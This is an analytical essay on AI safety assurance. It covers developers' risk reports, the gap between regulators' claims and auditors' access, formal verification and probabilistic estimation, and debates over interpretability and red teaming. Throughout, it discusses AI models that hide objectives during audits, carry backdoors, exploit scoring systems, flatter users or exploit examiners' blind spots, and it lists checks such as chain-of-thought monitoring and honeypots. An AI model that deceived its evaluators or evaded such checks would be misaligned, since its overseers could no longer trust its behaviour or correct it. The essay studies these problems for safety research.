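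The report concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". An alignment score alone would have wrongly suggested that the risk had fallen, because Anthropic also judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. But the model was much more capable than its predecessors and worked with less supervision, so a smaller tendency to misbehave could still produce a larger risk.

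Much of the reassurance comes from experience with earlier models. Anthropic reasons in these steps:

1. Earlier models could not reliably have hidden a consistent bad goal across a huge volume of real use.
2. If one of them had pursued such a goal, warning signs would therefore have appeared.
3. None did, so Anthropic's way of building models tends not to produce such goals.
4. Mythos Preview came from a broadly similar process, so it is unlikely to have one either.

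This is a reasonable inference for goals that would often affect a model's behavior, since ordinary use covers far more interactions than any audit. It is weakest for a model that deliberately avoids suspicious behavior for months. Anthropic considers that very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, because it expects that weaker models would have tried this first, failed, and revealed the strategy. The company gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because that model was a bigger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors. It also reports that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a subtly misaligned model, but those experiments used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

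How much these expectations matter depends on how likely the reader thought misalignment was before the audit. Suppose a reader will accept at most a 0.5% chance that a model is misaligned after it passes an audit, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. A reader who starts at 1% needs an audit that catches about half of misaligned models. One who starts at 20% needs an audit that catches 98%, and the exercises with planted faults don't support a figure that high for faults in general. Anthropic's own audit had missed a model organism built to be hard to find. Redwood Research explicitly relies on a low starting estimate when it writes that today's assessments are not critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors", meaning before considering the assessment.

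A safety argument can reasonably rely on priors, just as doctors read a scan differently depending on whether the patient has symptoms. But those priors come from earlier models, so the argument weakens as new models differ more from them. Anthropic gave a similar warning in its report. After finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, the company wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

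### Ratings that build on one another

Later documents reuse earlier conclusions as premises. According to Anthropic, the risk report on Opus 4.6 put that model's risk at "very low but not negligible". The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a single model, first described the alignment risk as "low" in its summary. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. The mistake was minor, but the summary gave no probability that would have let readers notice it.

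The system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, argues for the model's safety by comparing it with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as very low risk. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. The argument is that Opus 5 is therefore safe enough if Fable 5 was.

The comparison saves work, and it is sound if both premises are true. But if the assessment of Fable 5 missed a fault and Opus 5 was equally bad, the fault would also go unnoticed in the case for Opus 5. This was a real possibility, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, and Anthropic's audits had not revealed how severe the misalignment in Mythos 5 was. The company raised its risk rating when it released Mythos 5.1.

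That revision counts in favour of publishing such arguments, because the company had a stated position to revise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of a further report from August, the blogger thezvi (2026) says he was at first sceptical of the series but now finds that it reveals a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. His favourable view assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst, which readers cannot check for themselves.

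### The audit gap

Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for developers to provide evidence about serious risks. Seth and Sankarapu ask whether an independent checker could verify the resulting claims. They define the audit gap as the difference between the access that a rule's safety claims assume and the access that independent checkers have. They measure access on a five-step scale adapted from earlier work.

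| Level of access | What the checker can use |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers to prompts |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as system cards and summaries of training data |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as activations or logs, usually under contract or in a secure computing environment |
| White-box | The weights, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a state body can obtain through its legal powers |

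Outside evaluators mostly test models' behaviour, under voluntary agreements with developers. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests are enough for many claims. These tests can show that a model has a capability, or that its bias or its errors on specified inputs stay within set limits. They cannot rule out hidden objectives or deception, since a model may conceal either during tests.

The two authors use the term "fragile assurance" for a safety claim that goes further than its evidence. A claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true. DeepMind's case and Anthropic's are fragile for different reasons. DeepMind released its tests, so others can rerun them, but the reviewers found that the results did not support the conclusion. Much of Anthropic's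 evidence comes from the company's training data and internal monitoring, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

### Twenty-one instruments and how the authors coded them

Seth and Sankarapu applied their scale to 21 governance instruments. Seventeen are laws, standards or guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are comparisons, including a vetoed California bill and companies' own safety frameworks. They rated an instrument green if checkers can already verify its claims, amber if checkers could verify them partly or with better access, and red if verification needs access that checkers do not have at scale. They rated 16 instruments amber and three red, split one between green and amber, and gave one no colour.

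One red row covers the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. Article 14 is meant to ensure that overseers of such a system can "correctly interpret" its output, but it sets no accuracy standard for explanations and no method for checking them. A developer could satisfy a permissive reading of the article by supplying a chart of which words the model attended to, and the overseer could still have little idea why the model answered as it did.

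California's SB-53 is also marked red. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. An earlier bill, SB-1047, which was vetoed, would have added an outside check before release and a way to shut a model down. A developer can comply fully with SB-53 even if nobody outside the company can confirm its conclusions about risk. Seth and Sankarapu separate compliance from outside confirmation, and a red mark does not mean that a law is badly drafted or that anyone has broken it.

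Singapore's AI Verify has the only partly green mark. It combines a software toolkit with a questionnaire, and it mostly covers properties that outsiders can test, such as bias and robustness. This narrower scope closes much of the gap between what it requires and what testing can establish.

The colours depend on several judgement calls. The authors define a row as green when checkers have at least the access that the accepted evidence assumes. Eight of the amber rows assume only behavioural access, which checkers have, so by that definition they would be green. SB-53 and Article 55 of the EU Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, have the same access code, yet one is red and the other amber. The authors seem to have coded the access needed to verify the strongest claim they read into each instrument. That is arguably more useful, but it makes the colours depend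 on how they read the text.

They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their discussion also counts four red rows where the table has three, apparently because it lists the vetoed bill twice. They found that changing the colours of five contested rows did not affect their main conclusion that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives, but that conclusion never depended on the colours. The count of instruments is much weaker evidence of the size of the gap.

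### A proposal for checking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence about a model's internals to the voluntary tests already run before release. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim with a linear probe, an experiment showing which internal components the refusals depend on, and a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training. An outside checker would repeat all three in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights hidden, and would publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up.

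Requiring three kinds of evidence makes the safety claim less likely to depend on one misleading technique. The standard for the probe, an AUROC of at least 0.95, is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims met that standard and still missed most deceptive runs at its strictest threshold. A regulator would learn more from a standard that set a minimum detection rate at a stated rate of false alarms.

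A checker must also be able to score each claim on a set of examples. This allows the claim that a model refuses to help with weapons but excludes the claim that it has no hidden objective. The pilot would therefore at first leave out the claims for which the authors say internal evidence is most necessary. They expect the pilot to work now on models with roughly 7 to 70 billion weights, but think current secure environments cannot handle the largest models. They say governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if internal evidence cannot be made reproducible.

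### Grading how much assurance is needed and supplied

Other industries demand stronger evidence for riskier products. The car industry's safety standard grades a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it, and how well someone could control it. A worse grade calls for more rigorous evidence. DeepMind's reviewers applied the same three questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and judged the case highly critical because the harm was severe by definition, the model might affect products with billions of users, and covert behaviour would be hard to control. The medicines assistant would score lower on severity, so its developer could reasonably offer less rigorous evidence.

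The assurance a check provides also needs a grade. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades assurance by how confident the auditor is in a claim. Such a grade is meaningful only alongside that claim, so a regulator using it would need to set both the claim and the level of confidence.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* instead grades how the developer works. Its assessors interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, and score each stage of the work against a table of good practice. Such an assessment would supply some of the evidence about the company that DeepMind's reviewers found missing. So far the researchers have tried the method on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and have interviewed six experts about the method. They do not claim to have shown that a better process causes safer results.

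Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no agreed standard defines a rigorous audit of the most advanced models. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. This could close much of the audit gap at Anthropic. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents alone are useless to an auditor, who mainly needs access to people. He also fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

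Anthropic would keep the right to remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but it could not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. Allowing the auditor to say publicly that a removal had weakened a conclusion, without revealing the material, would address part of her concern.

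It also matters when a safety case is written. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, apply the idea to training. Under the company's proposal for agreed capability levels, a developer would have to make its argument while it could still stop or change the training. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before any customer had it, so a safety case written only for the release would have come too late to cover that use.

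## What mathematical proof adds and what it leaves out

A safety case can cite a mathematical proof as well as test results. The medicines assistant could pass any number of tests and still recommend a dangerous dose in answer to the next question. A proof could rule that out for every question, provided someone can state mathematically what the assistant must never do.

### What a guarantee consists of

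Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with such proofs. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor, a fault that only a secret trigger sets off, and make it cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Their alternative has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the medicines assistant, it would cover how people act on advice and how a dose affects bodies of different weights and ages.
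- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that no answer may carry more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing an overdose.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" to cover more than strict proof. They also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as computing time grows.

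A valid proof avoids several of the errors that weaken tests. It covers every input within the scope of its statement, so it doesn't miss failures there because they are rare. A model can't get around the proof by behaving well only when it recognises a test, because the proof also covers inputs that look like real use.

The remaining errors are in the proof's assumptions. If the world model omits the fact that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, the proof could be flawless and the assistant could still poison someone who takes paracetamol with one of those remedies. If the specification mentions only overdoses, an assistant that recommends uselessly small doses satisfies it.

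Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for an imperfect world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε, the maximum chance of failure at each step, is 1 in 10,000, the proof guarantees a 90% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. The true chance may be higher, but the proof can't show that.

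### A property that tools can already prove

The standard example is an image classifier whose answer should not change when the image changes slightly. If x is the original image and x′ an altered one, the property is

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

There are infinitely many such images if brightness varies continuously, so nobody can test them all. A verifier works with ranges instead. Take a toy network that reads two brightness values, a and b, and computes

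h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a − b)

It answers "cat" when h₁ − h₂ is positive. For an image with a and b both at 0.5, the difference is 1. If a and b can each change by up to 0.1, h₁ stays between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2, so the difference is at least 0.6. This two-line proof shows that the answer is "cat" for every image in that range.

With changes of up to 0.3, the same method fails. It gives h₁ a minimum of 0.4 and h₂ a maximum of 0.6, so it cannot rule out a difference of −0.2. But no image in the range produces both values, and the true minimum difference is 0.4, so the failed proof does not reveal a fault. A verifier can get the right answer by treating a ≥ b and a < b as separate cases, but the number of cases can double with every neuron, and real networks have far more than two neurons.

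Better verifiers keep this growth under control for moderately large networks. Research teams compare them at VNN-COMP, an annual competition that held its seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). In past benchmarks, tools have proved that VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is robust to limited changes to particular images. A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times larger.

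Even for the toy network, where size is not a problem, the proof shows only that the network's answer stays the same for images close to one particular image. It does not show that the image contains a cat. If the network mislabels that image, the proof guarantees that it gives the nearby images the same wrong label.

### Turning understanding into shorter proofs

If an investigator knows how a network works, a proof about it may need to consider fewer cases. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use such knowledge to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each transformer had a single layer and had learned to read a list of K numbers and output the largest.

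Running the model on every possible list is itself a proof. A computer can do this for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, of which there are about 17 million, but not for lists of twenty, of which there are about 10^36. If the investigator finds that the model attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it, they can instead build a proof by checking how strongly the model prefers each number to each smaller one, which involves only a few thousand pairs, and putting a limit on how much everything else could affect the output.

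Gross and colleagues built proofs of a model's accuracy using different amounts of understanding of the model, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding made the proofs shorter. The accuracy they could prove also measured how faithful an explanation was, because it fell further below the true accuracy when the explanation described the model less faithfully. They could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about how the model copies the number it attends to, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the model from the proofs.

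The main obstacle in "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" was compounding structureless errors, the small errors that an explanation of the model does not account for. Suppose there are 100, each of which could shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.1. A proof has to allow for all 100 shifting the output in the same direction, for a total of 1. A model with a safety margin of 0.5 would almost always be right, but the proof would fail.

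Follow-up work has used the method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites later studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, presents compact proofs as a way to check explanations that researchers obtained by other means. A program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A tight bound from a short computation counts in the explanation's favour. This gives interpretability research a strict test, but the method is still far from being able to certify a chat assistant.

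### Estimates that new evidence can overturn

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case bounds with guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has built a research programme around a similar idea. It wants to use formal rules to calculate how a network will behave from its weights, while accepting that a later discovery may overturn the result.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, and each holds once in a million inputs. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

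10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate rates, whereas observing the catastrophe would take around 10^18. But multiplying the rates gives the probability of catastrophe only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Butler and Finelli's warning about multiplying failure rates for aircraft software applies here, so ARC's method needs a reliable account of how the parts of a model depend on one another.

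An algorithm would use that account to produce the estimate. ARC does not expect people to read it, and it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

ARC published its strongest result so far in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The task was to estimate the average output of a given multilayer perceptron (MLP) over random inputs without running it. An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a function such as ReLU. The MLPs in the paper were untrained, with random weights.

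Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the approximate distribution of the activations. It tracks averages, variances and more complex correlations, and it tracks more of them when the user wants a more accurate answer. For a network with n neurons in each layer and a target error of ε, the computing time grows as follows:

sampling: n²/ε²

ARC's method: n/ε²

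Wu and colleagues proved this advantage for networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, when the target error is small enough. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, though it often took longer to run because the team had not optimised the code for the hardware.

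The results for rare events matter more for safety. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computing as N random samples would take, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in N to within 30%. At least for these networks, the method avoids the limit that the rule of three places on testing.

The method does not yet work on trained networks, which are the ones that matter, because training creates specific, complicated correlations that the method would discard. Even on random networks, it breaks down as depth grows, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve it. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

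A version for trained models would also need a defined quantity to estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists what is still missing, including a way to handle real-world inputs and a mathematically defined function that scores how good an output is. That function is a safety specification, so ARC's approach still has to define harm even though it requires less than a proof.

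Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

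### Proofs about bodies and societies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone could build the world model. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules for deriving what a molecule will do in a body, and a prover would also need accurate data about that particular body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal for guaranteed safe AI would in effect require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

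Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and make three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need accurate predictions, so such predictions must be possible. Third, every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

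A mathematical proof can make its assumptions explicit, which is an advantage over a conclusion published without an argument. But those assumptions can still be false or too weak to prove anything useful.

The argument from dangerous AI is less convincing. To do harm, a system needs to predict one course of events well enough to bring it about, while a proof of safety has to cover every course of events that matters. A poisoner can know that a dose is lethal without knowing which doses are safe for every patient. The system's knowledge might also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

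Including uncertainty also has a drawback. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. If the set includes a user who takes ten times the recommended dose, the verifier may be unable to approve any advice about doses, but if it excludes that user, the guarantee doesn't protect them.

Proponents also expect AI to make proofs much easier to find. This would help with verification, because a computer can check a finished proof even if whatever produced it is unreliable. But the proof would not show that the world model is accurate, so the objection is strong against promises that an assistant will never harm anyone. It is weak where engineers already understand the system well, as with a robot arm in a cage or a piece of software.

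### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running the largest practical trial of the idea, a programme called *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has £59 million of backing, according to its page on ARIA's site. In its original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against such guarantees.

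The programme has since dropped part of this plan, stopping a funding round for machine-learning research just before applications closed. In November 2025, ARIA explained that the programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, thought the round would more likely than not have selected no team, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025).

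In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it moved the £18 million set aside for that research into tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA is now funding eight projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are correct.

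Software is a sensible place to start because proofs have worked there. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to require enormous human effort as systems grew, but AI may reduce that effort.

The change also narrows what the programme will prove. Its first proofs will mostly concern things that AI systems help to make, such as software, rather than how the AI systems themselves behave. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Verification does help in one way, because a company can accept code from an AI it doesn't trust if the code comes with a valid proof. Ammann acknowledges that people must then examine the specifications and assumptions with great care, because most of the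 remaining trust rests on them. They also need evidence that the proof applies to the version of the system in use.

### A proof and a test for the same assistant

The developer of the medicines assistant could use a proof today if the claim were narrow enough. Suppose the assistant must put every dose in a separate numeric field, and a small program shows the user that number only if it is no higher than the limit in an official table. Engineers could prove that the program never displays a number above the limit, whatever the assistant writes in response to any question, including an attacker's.

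The assistant could still harm someone if the table contains a mistake, the user enters the wrong weight, or the text beside the number includes advice to take another dose an hour later. Testing with realistic questions could catch all of these, including dangers nobody had thought to specify, but a clean result would only put an upper limit on their combined rate.

A regulator needs the proof to know whether the displayed number can ever exceed the limit, and the test to know how often the assistant gives dangerous advice. If testing reveals a dangerous answer in which the number is within the limit, the proof is still valid, but the developer has learned that the specification was incomplete. The developer may be able to extend it and prove the stronger version.

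## Whether tools without guarantees are useful safety research

Nobody has proved that most of what an AI system does is safe, and developers rely on tools that can miss faults. Researchers disagree about how much effort such tools deserve. Defenders see them as ordinary engineering, which makes most technologies safer but none perfectly safe. Critics think they take up scarce researchers' time and give developers false confidence. Few people on either side expect a guarantee, so they mainly disagree about what effect imperfect tools have.

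### Gradual progress or a single chance

In *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019), a discussion on a forum for safety researchers, one contributor complained of a wave of optimism about interpretability and said the optimists had no good answers to sceptical questions. Another replied that the value of interpretability depends on how AI develops. In this contributor's view, interpretability is unlikely to satisfy someone who expects a sudden jump in ability or wants proof that an advanced AI is safe. But if abilities grow gradually, regular engineering practices should work well, and interpretability and red teaming are obvious ones to try.

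The contributor would not make this defence if a single failure meant that "we lose", because regular engineering gives high but not perfect reliability. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could learn from the failure as engineers learn from a bridge collapse.

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, held a similar view. According to Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019), he was optimistic largely because he believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that researchers would correct safety problems as they appeared. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a very roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. Someone who puts that chance much lower has less reason to rely on correcting mistakes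 afterwards.

The sceptic on the forum answered that people may notice a problem and still do nothing. Many people think social media recommendation algorithms damage public debate, but competition keeps companies using them. The defender called this a problem of social coordination, which engineering cannot solve. The sceptic then agreed that interpretability might help people notice a misaligned AI, and had mainly objected to the hope that it would solve alignment. The sceptic also supported the research, because no other approach looked promising either and it seemed best to try many.

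A developer who finds that a model has learned the wrong thing can discard it and start again. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reports that Olah, an interpretability researcher, thought this was the most important way the tools could help. As the earlier calculations about discarding models showed, it works only if the next attempt is reasonably likely to be sound.

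A third contributor to the thread considered what follows if researchers' explanation of a network is wrong 10% of the time. Engineers who ignore quantum mechanics also use a slightly wrong model of a bridge, but nothing about the bridge makes the cases where their model fails more likely to occur. The contributor later recognised that an AI trying to deceive its examiners might seek out the cases where their explanation fails. A 10% error rate is therefore tolerable for accidental faults but could be disastrous if the AI exploits the errors.

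### A portfolio of imperfect checks

Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who expects the Jacobian lens to be moderately useful in audits, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning was that a deceptive model can output whatever its examiners want to hear, but its internal computations would be much harder to fake. In 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind.

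Nanda now thinks this reasoning is an "isolated demand for rigor", because interpretability can also miss deception, the same flaw used to reject behavioural tests. Superposition hides concepts, the tools make errors, and an investigator who finds no sign of deception cannot tell whether the tools missed it. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. He doubts that any current kind of method will reach that level for AI far more capable than people, though he says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

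He concludes that developers should combine many imperfect checks. Besides interpretability, he lists several that need only a model's text:

- Have another model read its chain of thought for suspicious intentions.
- Edit the chain of thought so that the model believes it is not in a test.
- Ask many copies the same questions and look for inconsistencies.
- Fine-tune the model to be more forthcoming.
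- Set up honeypots.

Interpretability would add evidence whose errors differ from those of other checks, and would make deception riskier for the model. Nanda does not rank it first, and thinks monitoring the chain of thought is an easier gain. He also thinks a method is worth having if it helps with the first very powerful systems, even if it would fail on later ones.

Some readers of his argument doubted that the chain of thought would stay readable, because future models might reason in internal activations instead of words. Another reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. One reply was that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain.

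Nanda is right that rejecting every tool that can miss a fault would leave developers with nothing to use. But his argument does not resolve an earlier critic's main concerns, which were how much any particular tool adds and whether the same researchers could have done more good elsewhere.

### Segerie's critique of interpretability

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of the 20 possible benefits of interpretability that Nanda had listed. He thought using it to audit a model for deception was out of reach. One proposal was to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones, but nobody knew how to define a feature or recognise a complete list. Even for a two-layer network, researchers who refined their explanation four times recovered only 86% of the network's performance.

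Segerie also thought the research could do harm by giving developers a false sense of control or by leading to discoveries that make AI more capable. His example was the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer from its middle layers and resembles a method other researchers used to make models run faster. Even perfect interpretability would not stop a careless company from releasing a dangerous model.

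His most practical objection was that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability when work on coordination between companies and governments, or on preventing deception, would reduce the risk more. One way to prevent deception was to build systems that must reason in readable text, so that people could monitor their plans without decoding activations.

Critics replied that this was the wrong way to judge basic science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Segerie answered that the same defence would justify any research. The comparison with electricity is a good reason for some people to study how networks work, but it isn't a basis for deciding how many. Others argued that good behavioural tests would need interpretability, and that detecting deception without it would be even harder.

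Segerie later wrote that some of his claims were no longer correct. He had become more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. But he kept his view of the field's priorities. Sparse autoencoders have since been worse at detecting known concepts than hoped, which weakens one of his reasons for optimism.

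Other evidence counts against his original claim about auditing. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model trained to exploit its scoring system showed no misalignment on their main behavioural measure, but an autoencoder found more activity than normal in a feature they associated with a "toxic persona". Looking inside a model can therefore reveal a difference that a behavioural test misses, as the Jacobian lens also did when it revealed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of the blackmail test. The OpenAI result does not show that an autoencoder would find an unknown fault, because the researchers already knew that the model had learned to cheat.

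### Too complex to explain

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a narrower criticism, of the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and circuits. The essay compares this to predicting the weather by tracing every molecule in the air. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. Compressing the weights into such an explanation discards rare cases, which may well include dangerous behaviour.

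The essay then reviews the field's record and calls the returns on this research "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but in a 2020 study some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind researchers said they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

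In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers objections of this kind, though he does not name this essay. He writes that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also argues that analysis has already improved models. In 2013, for example, researchers used a new way of visualising a network's workings to find a better image classifier.

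On safety, however, Potts largely agrees with the critics. He wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety, and he thinks most gains have come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. As far as the public knows, people noticed it in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions, without analysing its circuits.

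If Potts's livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing and rely on it in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and people attack the systems harder. His position is close to Nanda's, though he relies more on tests for now.

The AI Frontiers essay also recommends a way of looking inside models, representation engineering, and says its authors have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The deception probes described earlier similarly look for a pattern across many neurons, and in one study they caught almost all deceptive responses. But working at this higher level does not always help. In AuditBench, the investigator did worse when a model's activations were changed to make it more honest than with chat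 alone. The evidence supports the essay's doubts about explaining whole models through their circuits much more than it supports abandoning internal tools in general.

### Red teaming as "security theater"

Behavioural testing also has critics. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by companies, and 104 research papers. They argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people without making them much safer.

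All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The companies proposed or made other changes, but often published too little for outsiders to judge whether the changes had worked. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites its testing as assurance without saying what it found or fixed.

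The exercises also differed greatly in what they could have found. Paid crowdworkers and visitors to a public event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while some company efforts lasted six or seven months. Under time pressure, some testers kept returning to a kind of harm that was easy to provoke. If they reported no harm of a harder kind, that might mean only that nobody had tried to provoke it.

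It also matters who does the testing. Employees may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, and outsiders usually have no power to enforce such a recommendation. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams, with rules that require the company to disclose the team's recommendations. They also suggest settling some questions before testing begins, such as what threat the team is looking for and how much risk would be acceptable.

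The survey by Feffer and colleagues also contains good evidence for red teaming. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They therefore describe existing tests as "necessary but perhaps insufficient". They chose the cases from public reports, so the sample may not represent what companies do privately. Their criticism is strongest against a company that cites the existence of a test as evidence of safety, and much weaker against one that publishes what its testers found and how it responded.

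### When an imperfect test lowers the risk

A worked example shows what each side has to establish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the medicines assistant has a serious fault, and that its other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, would stop 40% of the resulting harm. Without a test, the risk of harm is

10% × 60% = 6%

Suppose the developer also uses a test that catches half of serious faults, and the developer removes 60% of the faults it finds. That removes 30% of all serious faults, so the risk falls to 4.2%. The test reduces the risk this much even though it has no guarantee, misses as many faults as it finds, and sometimes doesn't change what the developer does.

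Suppose instead that a clean result persuades the developer to drop the other safeguards. There are now two ways for harm to occur:

- The test finds the fault and the developer does not act. The chance of this is 2%, and the other safeguards, still in place, reduce the risk to 1.2%.
- The test misses the fault and the developer drops the safeguards. The chance of this is 5%, and nothing reduces it.

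The total is 6.2%, slightly more than with no test at all. Testing has made the product more dangerous, although every finding was correct.

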